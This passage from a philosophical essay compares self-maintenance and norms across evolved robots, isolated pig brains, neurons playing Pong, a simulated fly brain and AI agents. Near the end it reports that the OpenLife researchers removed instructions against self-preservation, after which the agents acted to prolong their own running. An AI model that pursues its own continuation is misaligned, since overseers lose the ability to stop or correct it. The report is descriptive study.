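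Death on such a map would be a lasting loss of dots and lines that left the robot unable to switch between activities or complete them. Tracking this loss lets us judge how badly a disturbance has damaged the organization of behaviour. But a map can lose its structure without that loss being bad for anything, just as a broken pattern on a screen is not bad for the screen. Whether the robot has norms depends on what holds the structure together, and two simpler simulations illustrate this.

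### A robot that adapts to inverted vision

Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, put a simulated robot through something like Kohler's experiment. The robot has light sensors on its left and right, and a network of model neurons connects them to its motors. Networks of this type follow two standard equations:

- τ dy/dt = −y + Σwz + I
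- z = 1/(1 + e^−(y + b))

Here y is the internal state of a neuron, and τ determines how slowly it changes. I is any input from a sensor. Each neuron that connects to this one contributes its own firing rate, z, multiplied by the strength of the connection, w. The second equation turns a neuron's internal state into a firing rate between 0 and 1, and b shifts the point at which the neuron becomes active.

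Di Paolo added a rule by which neurons change their own connections. In simplified form, the change in a connection is

Δw = ηp × z₁z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the firing rates of the two neurons and η is a rate of learning. The important term is p, which is zero as long as the activity of the receiving neuron stays within set bounds. A moderately active neuron therefore keeps its connections as they are. If its activity becomes too high or too low, its incoming connections start to change, and they go on changing until the activity returns to the permitted range.

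Artificial evolution then set the details of the network. A program generated many robots, scored them, and bred variations on the best. To score well, a robot had to approach a long series of lights and keep its neurons within their bounds. None of the robots experienced inverted vision during evolution.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors of the evolved robots. At first the robots could no longer find the lights, since a light on the left now looked like a light on the right. But after a while they began to approach the lights again.

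After the robot's sensors were swapped, its own movements produced unfamiliar input, which could push neurons out of bounds and make their connections change. Evolution had favoured networks whose neurons were stable while the robot was approaching lights, so when such a network became stable again, it tended to return to that behaviour. The robot could therefore recover without detecting that it was going the wrong way.

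This result is striking because a standard that refers only to neurons restored a relation between the robot and the world. But Di Paolo, rather than the network, chose the bounds that define this standard. Evolution tied them to light-seeking because he had made light-seeking part of the score. If he had rewarded robots for avoiding lights, the same mechanism could have restored avoidance. Staying out of bounds also changes only a neuron's connections; the neuron does not wear out or die.

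In *Toward Spinozist robotics* (2007), Iizuka and Di Paolo extended the design to a robot with two separate regions of stable neural activity, each for a different kind of light-seeking. They wanted to show that a preference can be a constraint on behaviour that the behaviour itself helps to shape, and need not be located in any one component. The robot has more freedom than its predecessor because its own history affects which light it approaches, but the designers still supplied the two options.

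Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) argue in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* that a system whose identity a designer has fully specified, and which cannot regenerate its own constitution, can only follow the laws in its design, however adaptive it looks. Like *Defining Agency*, the paper defines autonomy by a network of precarious processes and leaves open the possibility that processes other than metabolism could form one. A designer who wanted to make an autonomous system would have to set up the conditions and let the system form itself.

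### A robot that forms habits

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) tried to get closer to that ideal by giving a robot no task. They compare their controller to a field of grass, where people wear down the grass as they cross and others then prefer to walk where it is already worn.

The field in this case is an abstract space in which each point stands for one combination of sensor and motor values. With one sensor and one motor the space has two dimensions, and with two of each it has four. As the robot moves around its environment, its current state traces a path through this space. Along the way the controller lays down markers, or nodes, wherever there are few already. A node records where the state was and how it was changing at the time. Each node also has a weight, w, which starts at zero and then changes as follows:

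- dw/dt = −1 + 10d
- d = 2/(1 + e^(1000r²))

Here r is the distance between the node and the robot's current state, with each sensor and motor scaled from 0 to 1. The term d measures closeness, and it equals 1 when the robot's state is at the node and falls almost to zero a short distance away.

An unvisited node therefore loses 1 unit of weight per unit of time, and a node gains 9 while the robot's state coincides with it. Its weight has no net change if the robot spends a tenth of its time exactly in that state and the rest far away. A nearby state also adds weight, but not enough to offset the loss if it is more than about 0.054 away.

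A node's influence is 2/(1 + e^(−0.0025w)), where w is its weight. A new node has an influence of 1. If the robot never returns, the influence halves after about 440 units of time and keeps falling towards zero. Frequent visits can raise it, but never beyond 2.

The nodes then steer the robot. Each one pushes the motors to change as they were changing when the controller laid it down, and also pulls the robot's state back towards the old path. If g is the direction from the current state to the node, and u is the direction in which the old path ran, the pull is

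g − (g · u)u

This removes the part of g that lies along the path, so the pull acts only sideways. The original paper misprinted this formula. Egbert and Barandiaran (2015) corrected it in a *Corrigendum*, and their simulations had always used the correct version. The controller averages the effects of all the nodes, weighting close and influential ones most heavily. It cannot directly control the sensor readings, which change only as the robot moves.

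In the first experiment, a robot with one motor and one sensor moved along a line past a light. For 20 units of time, an external program made it swing back and forth on one side of the light. The nodes then controlled the robot, and it kept swinging with about the same rhythm and at the same distance. When the experimenters moved it back to its starting point at time 35, it soon resumed the same motion. It could not have learned to change its swing after ten seconds, because the controller has no clock and responds only to the current state of its sensors and motors.

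The next robot had two wheels and two sensors and moved on a flat surface. Egbert and Barandiaran trained different copies to drive straight to a light, to wiggle towards it, or to avoid it. Training lasted 100 units of time, and every 50 units the experimenters moved the robot to a random position. Afterwards the copies kept their trained behaviours for longer than nodes remain effective without reinforcement, because each behaviour kept leading the robot back through the states that renewed its nodes.

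The last experiment involved no training. The experimenters filled the space with 5,000 nodes along 100 random paths, placed the robot at random, and let it run for 100 units of time. They repeated this many times and sorted the movements by eye into five kinds, including one in which the robot circled the light in a square with rounded corners. All five kept the robot within a certain range of distances from the light. Other random starting sets of nodes produced robots that stayed away from the light, or that had habits of both sorts. Some habits led into others. For example, one robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until it reached a region where different nodes controlled its movement.

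| Simulation | Programmed in or selected for | Emerged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted vision | Bounds on neural activity, the rule for changing connections, selection for approaching lights | Recovery of light-seeking after the sensors were swapped |
| Habits | Reinforcement, decay, the pull towards familiar states, the robot's body and surroundings | Which movements lasted, and how one led to another |

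The robot in the habit model determines more of its own behavior than Di Paolo's robot does, since nobody chose the rounded square. Egbert and Barandiaran's *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) found that the form of a habit depends on the robot's senses. The habits of robots that relied on vision resembled one another more than they resembled those of robots that relied on hearing. Egbert and Barandiaran see this as a shift from asking how a robot solves a problem to asking how it comes to have problems. They think a habit that will fade unless the robot repeats it has a problem of its own.

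### Whose norms are they?

A smoker's habit also keeps itself going, and it may kill the smoker. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can harm its "host", and that habits can compete with or support one another. A defender of habit-based norms might welcome such cases, because if habits only served the body, there would be little reason to think they had standards apart from the body's.

But a tapeworm also maintains itself inside a host, and on the organizational account it has its own norms, not the host's. If a smoking habit is like a tapeworm, what is good for the habit gives the smoker no reason to light a cigarette.

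Barandiaran answers that the agent is the whole network of habits, so a habit goes wrong when it undermines the others. Smoking, for example, might make it impossible to keep up an old habit of running. This works for habits that disrupt a person's life, but less well for an addiction that organizes it, so that friendships, meals and breaks from work all depend on the addiction. Because giving it up would disrupt those other habits, coherence among habits would count in favour of the addiction, and only the body's norms would count against it.

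Endless repetition is also an odd model of success. Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that purposeful action normally ends itself, because the agent succeeds, fails or gives up. Often the agent then has no definite aim for a while, and a small event can prompt a new one. They imagine someone who puts down a page, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, and decides to work in the garden. They regard action that never ends as compulsive and possibly pathological, like a moth's attraction to a candle. The robot that circles its light indefinitely looks closer to this compulsion than to normal purposeful action.

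Most human habits last because people resume them after stopping. A person who walks to work stops on arrival and sets out again the next day. Unlike a single loop, a network with transitions between activities can accommodate this pattern. This is a good reason to look for norms in networks, as Barandiaran does, though networks can also produce compulsive behavior.

The comparison with grass suggests that self-reinforcement may be too common to produce norms. A trail lasts because people use it, and they use it because it is there. A river likewise deepens its bed, which keeps the river in place. Yet we don't think a trail has failed at anything when it becomes overgrown. If habits have norms, those norms must come from something that trails lack.

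*Defining Agency* suggests what this could be, since it requires an agent to adjust its interactions in ways that help maintain its own processes. A trail doesn't do this. As it becomes overgrown, fewer people use it, so it becomes overgrown faster. The simulated habits do slightly better, because the pull of the nodes brings a displaced robot back to its old path. But this pull works the same way whether the habit is strong or about to disappear. The robot doesn't detect when a node is losing weight, and it never moves toward a node because that node is fading. Egbert and Barandiaran say they have not yet studied in detail how well habits adapt in order to persist, and they leave open whether a single habit could amount to autonomy.

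The neurons in Di Paolo's inverted-vision robot respond when their activity leaves a permitted range, and they keep changing until it returns, but nothing in the robot would perish if they failed. The habit model has patterns that can perish, but it cannot detect when they are in danger. A cell can perish and can also detect the danger, and the case for norms in behaviour needs a system that can do both.

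Even the danger of perishing is partly an artefact of the program. Nodes lose weight because the programmers wrote −1 in an equation where they could have written 0, whereas membrane molecules in a protocell break down because of their chemistry. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that the model contains no thermodynamics, and they call its habits dissipative only in the mathematical sense that the process cannot run backwards.

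The decay is also gentler than it sounds, because the controller averages the effects of nearby nodes, so an old node loses influence only to fresher ones. If all the nodes that mattered at a given point had faded equally, their average would not change, and a robot that returned there would follow them just as closely. An abandoned habit in this model disappears because other habits replace it, whereas a starved protocell bursts or runs down whether or not anything takes its place.

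Di Paolo and Iizuka's general reply to such objections is that a model is not supposed to be an instance of what it models, and can be useful while leaving out most of the phenomenon. On this view, the programmed decay represents something that happens in brains without being programmed. When Wiesel and Hubel closed kittens' eyes, for example, the kittens lost working connections from those eyes. This is a fair defence of the simulation as an illustration, but it means that the evidence for habit-based norms has to come from animals, where the decay is a process in living tissue. Whether such norms could exist without a living base is therefore a further question.

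The evidence from animals is suggestive at best. People who wear inverting goggles relearn how to move even though they are safe and well fed. Their relearning could be the repair of a damaged network of habits, but it could equally serve the body's long-term need for accurate movement or the wearer's wish to stop bumping into things.

Egbert and Barandiaran mention a better case, from research on rats. A rat that has repeatedly taken one route to water may keep taking it when it is short of salt, even though another route leads to saltier water. The habit overrides the bodily need, so metabolism is not determining what the rat does. But the rat may only be failing to meet the body's standard, not following one set by the habit. To find out, an experimenter would have to threaten the habit, perhaps by altering the maze, and see whether the rat changed other parts of its behaviour to preserve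 it.

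## Neurons and brain models kept running without an organism

Neurons can keep working outside an animal. Researchers have kept neurons firing in dishes for months and a pig's brain running on a machine for hours, and programmers have simulated a fly's brain in software. Each arrangement removes different support that a body normally provides to a nervous system, so comparing them gives some idea of what support a control layer needs.

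### What a vat would have to do

In the usual version of philosophy's brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, scientists remove a person's brain, keep it alive in a tank of nutrients and wire it to a computer that imitates the signals from the body, and the person notices no difference. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010) examines what the tank would have to do for this to work and concludes that it would have to be a body.

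Their argument begins with the blood supply. When a group of neurons becomes more active, nearby vessels widen and bring it more blood. Because the brain's needs change from moment to moment and from place to place, a tank that supplied every part at a fixed rate would soon leave some parts undersupplied. The brain also regulates its own supply. To get more glucose, it triggers the release of cortisol and adrenaline, hormones that help raise blood glucose. Similar loops through other organs control salts and water. The tank would have to respond to these signals as well as keep the brain alive.

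The computer faces a similar problem, because the signals that leave the eye depend on where the brain has just pointed it. The computer would have to follow every eye movement the brain ordered and update the signal in each fibre of the optic nerve to match. Muscles add another difficulty. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, the feeding muscles respond slowly and in ways that depend on what they did before, so the nerves alone do not determine the movement. Cosmelli and Thompson find it hard to imagine a supercomputer imitating all this by stimulating nerve endings, and they think the brain would need real organs for sensing and moving.

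They end with two requirements for the brain and vat as a single system. It must regulate the flow of matter and energy through itself and its own sensing and movement in the outside world. They present this as a null hypothesis, to be held until evidence overturns it.

Thompson and Cosmelli are mainly interested in consciousness. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011) uses the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment to argue that the minimal biological requirements for consciousness include a living body. The philosopher Ned Block had objected to earlier claims of this kind because a body might help to cause experience without being part of what experience consists of. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that brain and body affect each other so extensively that nobody yet knows how to separate what causes experience from what it consists of.

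Their claim about the vat can be tested without settling that dispute. If they are right, a brain should do badly on a machine that doesn't respond to its activity, and better on machines that do more of a body's work.

### Pig brains on machines

In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) connected the brain arteries of pigs from slaughterhouses to a system called BrainEx four hours after the pigs died. BrainEx pumped fluid at body temperature through each brain for six hours. The fluid contained no blood cells, but it had haemoglobin to carry oxygen and drugs to prevent cell death. A pump that imitated the pulse, a dialysis unit that kept the fluid's composition steady and a unit that added gases did part of the work of a heart, kidneys and lungs.

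The fluid reached even the smallest vessels. The brains used oxygen and glucose, and their vessels widened in response to a drug. Glial cells, which support neurons, released inflammatory signals when the researchers injected a bacterial substance. The researchers later cut slices from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and found neurons that could fire and were receiving signals across their synapses. Brains that received a simpler fluid swelled and broke down.

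The whole brains, however, showed no organized electrical activity. The fluid contained drugs that block neural activity, which may have contributed to this. Cutting the slices washed the drugs out, which may explain why single neurons could fire when the whole brain did not. But four hours without oxygen may also have done damage that six hours on the machine could not undo, so the flat recordings do not show whether such a brain could become active again. The researchers had anaesthetics ready and were prepared to cool the brains if organized activity returned, because a brain that regained some awareness might suffer, but they never had to do either.

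*Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) treats these brains as actual brains in vats. Unlike the brain in the philosophers' thought experiment, they showed no organized activity, even though they used oxygen at about the rate of brains in living animals. This fits the claim that metabolism powers neural activity without determining it, but it is weak evidence because the brains were given drugs that block neural activity.

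Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, kept brain activity going as well. They anaesthetized two living pigs, separated the head's circulation from the body's, and maintained it with a computer-controlled pump and an artificial lung for up to five hours. The brain stayed in the skull, and electrodes on its surface and deep inside it recorded almost the same activity on the machine as before.

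This counts against the first step of Cosmelli and Thompson's argument, at least in its simplest form. The pump reproduced a pulse recorded from the pig beforehand rather than following the brain's activity, and the researchers adjusted the gases once an hour. The brain probably coped because it still had its own blood vessels, which can direct a steady supply to the neurons that need it. Cosmelli and Thompson allow a brain in a vat to keep these vessels, and could say that part of the body was still directing the supply.

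The experiment was also short. The blood came from the pig itself and from donors, so it already contained hormones, nutrients and proteins made by other organs. The researchers added as much as 1.6 litres more over four hours. The machine could therefore use these substances for a few hours without being able to make them.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, found that isolated pig brains kept on circulating blood for six hours did better when a working pig liver shared the circuit. The brains without a liver swelled, and blood flow through one of their main arteries declined. With a liver, the flow stayed steady, more neurons survived in part of the hippocampus, and electrical activity was better, even though these brains had spent about four minutes longer without blood at the start. Glucose,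 lactate, acidity and oxygen did not differ significantly between the groups, so the liver probably helped in some other way.

The liver experiment supports the claim that a vat has to do more of a body's work than people usually assume. It gives less support to the claim that the brain must control the vat, because no nerves ran from the brain to the liver.

None of these machines depended on the brain, either. An animal's blood supply depends on its brain, which drives its breathing, but a laboratory pump runs on mains electricity and is repaired by technicians. The pump could supply everything a brain needs and still run unchanged after the brain died. Cosmelli and Thompson require the brain and vat together to be self-regulating, but their evidence is mostly about what the brain needs from the vat. For constitutive-interactive closure, the vat would also have to depend on the brain.

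### Neurons that play Pong

The isolated pig brains had no surroundings to act on. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that gave cultured neurons a very small simulated environment, the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. The researchers cultured up to about a million cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes, then connected the chip to the game. They called the system DishBrain.

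Eight electrodes carried the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer. Other electrodes recorded the cells' firing in two sets of areas. More firing in one set moved the paddle up, and more firing in the other moved it down. The cells then received one of two kinds of feedback:

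- After a hit, all eight electrodes gave 75-millivolt pulses together, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second.
- After a miss, the electrodes gave 150-millivolt pulses at random places and times for four seconds. Four seconds of quiet followed, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

This rule came from the free energy principle, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. According to this theory, self-organizing systems act to make their input more predictable. If neurons do this, random stimulation after each miss should lead them to miss less often.

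The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Over 239 sessions with 20 cultures, the average rally grew longer. It did not grow longer on chips with no cells, on chips with kidney cells (which do not fire), in cultures that moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball, or in a simulated game with a randomly moving paddle.

The average improvement was moderate, at about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells. These rough estimates come from dividing the t-statistic, which compares the average change with its uncertainty, by the square root of the number of sessions. The t-statistic was 6.15 over 101 sessions for mouse cells and 10.44 over 138 sessions for human cells. This calculation treats the sessions as independent, although many came from the same culture. The human cells also started out worse than the empty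 chips, which makes their improvement look larger, but both kinds of cell ended up ahead of every control.

A further 486 sessions tested the feedback. In one condition, a miss led only to silence and a restart. In another, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only cultures that received the full feedback improved significantly over time, though cultures in the silent condition later did better than those with no feedback at all. Kagan and colleagues call the condition without feedback open-loop, but the input still gave the ball's position relative to the paddle, so the cells' firing still affected what they received. The comparison therefore shows that the consequences of hitting and missing matter, but it is weaker evidence that improvement requires a closed loop.

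The cultures learned quickly but did not reliably retain what they learned from one session to the next. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared them with programs that used deep reinforcement learning, a common method of training artificial neural networks by reward. The cultures did better when both had the same amount of play. Such programs normally practise for much longer, so the comparison measures speed of learning, not how well either can eventually play.

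Some neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" in the title because many people use it for the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test. Kagan and colleagues meant being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition so broad that it would arguably cover *E. coli*. The word matters because people usually think that sentient beings deserve moral protection. *Playing Brains* (2023) discusses the ethical questions that DishBrain raises.

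Like the controller whose energy store someone else keeps full, the cells lasted just as long whether they played well or badly. An incubator kept them warm, and the researchers replaced half of their liquid medium every two days. In pilot tests, the cells did not tolerate more than an hour and a half of testing, probably because the wells warmed up and water evaporated, but a better score would not have prevented the heating or evaporation. The electrical stimulation that followed a miss did not threaten the cells either. In other pilot tests, cells survived an hour of stimulation at up to 3,000 millivolts, 20 times the voltage used after a miss.

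The researchers also decided what counted as success, as Di Paolo did for his light-seeking robot. If they had given the random stimulation after hits and the regular pulses after misses, the free energy principle implies that the cells should have learned to miss. The cells may have their own tendency to avoid unpredictable input, but the researchers made hitting the ball the way to avoid it.

Brain organoids are closer to a brain in structure. They are small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, and researchers can guide them to resemble a particular region, such as the cortex. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (2023) describes organoids that produced electrical activity similar to an EEG, a recording of brain waves from the scalp. The pig brains on BrainEx produced no such activity, although they were far larger and had most of their anatomy intact. Brain-like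 waves therefore do not require a body. They are not a form of control, however, because an organoid has nothing to sense or change unless someone connects it to electrodes. Most organoids also have no blood vessels, so nutrients reach the centre only by diffusion. Diffusion is slow over long distances, which keeps organoids small and also makes chemical signals too slow to steer a large animal.

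### A fly's brain in software

A simulation does away with the living cells as well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one from the connectome of an adult fruit fly, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. The model has about 127,400 neurons, which differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Each follows two equations:

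- dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T
- dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so input fades faster than the voltage responds to it. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. Each spike from an excitatory neuron raises g in the neurons it reaches by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and each spike from an inhibitory neuron lowers it by the same amount.

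According to the equations, a sudden rise in g increases the voltage by at most about 0.16 times that rise. A resting neuron has to gain 7 millivolts to fire, so about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver a spike at once, or fewer must do so repeatedly. The researchers took most of these values from earlier work on flies, and the effect of a single synapse was the only value they were free to adjust.

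When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. This depended on the fly's actual wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They also tested the model against living flies, using light to activate particular neurons. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would make the fly extend its proboscis. Ten of them did, as did 4 of the 95 types predicted not to. The model was therefore right about 101 types, while predicting no extension every time would have been right about 92. Across 164 predictions of various kinds, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the test of 106 cell types, most of which did not cause extension, the figure was 84%.

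The model leaves out much of what ties a fly's nervous system to its body. It has no neuromodulators, long-range peptides or internal states such as hunger. It also lacks direct electrical contacts between neurons, and its neurons fire only when something activates them. These gaps probably explain some of its errors. One cell type, Phantom, seems to promote feeding by silencing a neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit, but in the model that neuron was already silent. Another, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model, and a genetic test suggested that it depends on peptides.

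Real flies extend the proboscis to sugar when they are hungry, and earlier work by some of the same researchers found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons. In the simulation, the researchers set how fast those neurons fire, so in effect they also set how hungry the fly is. The model can reproduce a hungry fly's response to sugar, but not how the fly becomes hungry or how a meal ends its hunger.

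Spikes in the model use no metabolic energy, and its synapses never wear out. The computer uses electricity, but the simulated neurons do nothing to obtain it. The model also has no feedback loop through an environment, because nothing moves and no sugar arrives when the motor neuron fires.

A simulated body could supply this loop. A program could connect the brain model to an existing physics-based model of a fly's body, so that the brain model moves the body and receives signals about what it touches. But the connectome that Shiu and colleagues used covers the brain and not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. To make the fly walk, programmers would have to add a model of the nerve cord or a separate controller for the legs. The more this added part did by itself, the less of the walking would come from the fly's brain wiring.

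### Lacking an organism and lacking metabolism

The neurons in a dish and the simulated fly both operate without the organism that a nervous system normally serves, but only the neurons still metabolize.

| Case | Living cells? | Outside support | Loop through surroundings? | Does its activity help obtain that support? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pig brain on BrainEx | Yes | Machines, artificial fluid | No | No |
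| Pig's head on a pump | Yes | Machines, donor blood | No, under anaesthesia | No |
| Pong culture | Yes | Incubator, fresh medium | Yes, simulated | No |
| Organoid without electrodes | Yes | Incubator, fresh medium | No | No |
| Simulated fly brain | No | Computer, electricity | No | No |

A neuron in a dish still makes its own proteins, repairs its membrane and pumps out sodium. On the organizational account, it is a self-maintaining system with norms of its own. The culture lacks the larger organization in which the activity of many neurons helps to feed them all.

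An experimenter could restore a little of that organization by letting each hit release some fresh medium, so that a culture that played badly would starve. The cultures that Kagan and colleagues tested would probably not learn to feed themselves, because they improve within minutes but seem to start over each session, whereas a shortage of medium would probably take days to harm them. The experimenter would have designed only the link between hits and food, since the cells already need food. A programmer could also give the simulated fly an energy level that fell as it moved and rose as it ate, but the fly would need food only because the programmer had made the level fall.

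## Comparing AI systems with a nervous system that has no body

Like the simulated fly brain, a language model is a network that runs on a computer and does nothing to obtain its electricity. The fly model activates a motor neuron that moves no muscle, but a language model connected to suitable software can write programs, send messages and publish a book. How closely a language model resembles a nervous system depends on whether it answers a single question or works for weeks with a memory and tools.

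### A single reply and a continuing agent

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains how GPT-3, a language model from 2020, produces text. The model divides the text it receives into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into lists of numbers. These numbers pass in one direction through 96 blocks of arithmetic, which produce a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one of the highest-scoring tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. Later models also handle images and sound, but keep the same basic design.

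Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Further training favours answers that people, or other models, rate highly. The weights then stay fixed while the model is in use, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Even within a conversation, only the text carries over from one token to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

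A long-running agent also relies on notes. Surrounding software saves the model's plans and results and feeds them back to it later. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* explains that one run may call the model thousands of times and that an agent's memory can outlast any single task. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

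Some agents also act without waiting for a request. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described personal assistants, called dots, that take on ongoing responsibilities, such as watching for a suitable apartment or noticing that an internet bill has gone up. Each dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

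Unlike these assistants, which look after their users, the six agents in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) were supposed to look after themselves. They ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent combined an existing language model with a memory, tools and a timer that woke it on a schedule. Every call to the model used up part of a budget, and *OpenLife* counted running out of money as death.

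| Feature | Animal's nervous system | Language model answering one prompt | Long-running AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What builds it | The animal's own development and metabolism | Developers, through training | Developers, though the agent may write some of its own notes and tools |
| What powers it | ATP, made using food the animal finds | Electricity that a company buys | Electricity that a company or user pays for |
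| What determines its activity | Wiring, neuromodulators, earlier activity and the senses | Weights, the prompt and a random draw | The same, plus stored notes, tool results and often a timer |
| Recurrence | Continuous loops between neurons | Each new token becomes part of the next input | The same, plus notes that later sessions read |
| Link to surroundings | Continuous, through senses and muscles | One prompt and one reply | Repeated, through tools and the internet |
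| Internal signals of need | Many, including hunger, thirst and leptin | None | Few, but OpenLife has a budget |
| Effect on its own upkeep | Without feeding, the animal starves | None during the reply | Slight and indirect |

The agent resembles the nervous system more than the single reply does in most of these respects. The largest remaining differences are in what happens when the agent stops running.

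Cloudflare's *long running agents*, a guide for developers, explains that a long-running agent exists continuously but runs only intermittently. Between tasks, its memory stays in storage and it uses no computing power. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment. A brain cannot pause this way because it needs fuel almost constantly, even at rest. Storage devices eventually fail, but an agent can resume after a month of inactivity without having done anything to preserve itself.

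### Notes, budgets and survival

The OpenLife agents can change some of the conditions under which they run. Each has files that describe how it should act and who it takes itself to be. The software adds these files to the model's input whenever the agent wakes, and the agent can rewrite them for its next session.

Such a file is close to a constraint in Montévil and Mossio's sense, because it directs a session and stays unchanged until the session produces a new version. But the file would stay on the disk even if nobody rewrote it, whereas an enzyme decays and the cell has to replace it. The agent also doesn't produce the other things the session depends on, including the model's weights and the computer. Masumori and colleagues therefore don't claim closure or autopoiesis for their system.

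The budget works a little like leptin, the hormone that signals to a mouse's brain how much fat its body has stored. When money ran low, the agents saved, waited or changed strategy. Early in the experiment, a timer woke one agent every five minutes through the night. Each waking cost a few cents, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

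The agent's need for money was real in one sense, because calls to a language model cost money. But the researchers paid for those calls, and the agent depended on its budget only because of their accounting rule. They could have kept the agent running after its budget ran out, whereas nobody can remove a mouse's need for food.

The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running once it ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, enough for eight hours at that rate. A commercial assistant may contribute more to its own upkeep, since satisfied customers renew their subscriptions and the company uses the money to run its computers. But the customers and the company make those decisions, and an assistant can do its job well without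 considering its own survival.

The agents' interest in survival also came partly from what the researchers told them. OpenLife is built on an existing agent platform with standard instructions that the agent has no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life in the real world. The share of the agents' messages that were spontaneous then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues think the new wording probably caused much of this rise, but they made other changes during the same period and cannot separate the effects.

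### AI and the five conditions for regulation

Bich and colleagues wrote their five conditions for organisms, in which metabolism both builds the regulator and powers it. In an AI system, separate processes do the building and the powering. Training produces the model's weights, factories produce its chips, and a power station supplies its electricity.

**The organism makes the regulator.** An AI system fails this condition because it does not make its own model or hardware. An organism may use ready-made components if it assembles them itself, and the OpenLife agents do a little of this, since part of their software writes new tools when it finds one missing. But people supplied the model that writes the tools.

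**The regulator is decoupled from the processes that make it.** AI meets this condition better than a brain does. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to read a 1,750-token essay and write a 250-token summary. There are about 10¹¹⁷⁵ possible sequences of 250 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and each would take about the same amount of arithmetic. Someone who measured the computer's electricity use could estimate the summary's length but would learn almost nothing about its content.

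A shortage of energy also affects brains and computers differently. The neurons of underfed mice responded less precisely to what the mice saw. A computer chip with less power usually runs more slowly or stops, but its calculations still give the same results. An OpenLife agent is less decoupled, because it can check how much money it has left and act differently. But the balance affects the agent as information, and the electricity doesn't determine which words it produces.

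The model is also decoupled from its training, as Bich and colleagues define decoupling, even though training sets the weights that largely determine which replies are likely. Their criterion is whether a regulator's activity depends on how fast the system is making its components, and no new weights are made while the model replies. Similarly, development fixes much of the wiring of *C. elegans* before the worm responds to anything.

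Passing this test is not very impressive for an AI system, because any programmable computer has this decoupling from the start. Bich and colleagues point out that the designers of an artificial system impose the difference in timescales from outside, through how they build it and the goals they give it. A natural system, such as a bacterium, has to create that difference within itself while meeting the material needs of the whole.

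**A specific change sets the regulator off.** AI agents meet this condition because an incoming message, a program error or a timer signal can start them working, and none of these is a change in the amount of the agent's own components.

The nervous system switches an organism between different working states of the processes that build and maintain it. Most AI agents have no such processes. When Claude moves from one intermediate theorem to another, it changes its task without changing how it is maintained. An OpenLife agent that sets a longer interval between wakings comes closer, because it changes how quickly it uses up its budget.

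**The new state helps the organism survive.** This condition assumes that the system's survival is at stake. The OpenLife agents responded to trouble in roughly the right way. When their mass posting drew little response and their budgets were falling, they began writing pieces that only they could produce and looked for more suitable platforms. But these changes didn't earn enough to keep them running, and most AI agents never face such a problem.

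An ordinary AI agent therefore meets the conditions on decoupling and triggering, but not the three that require a self-maintaining system around the regulator. An AI system might still meet those three as part of a larger system.

### Cooling a data centre

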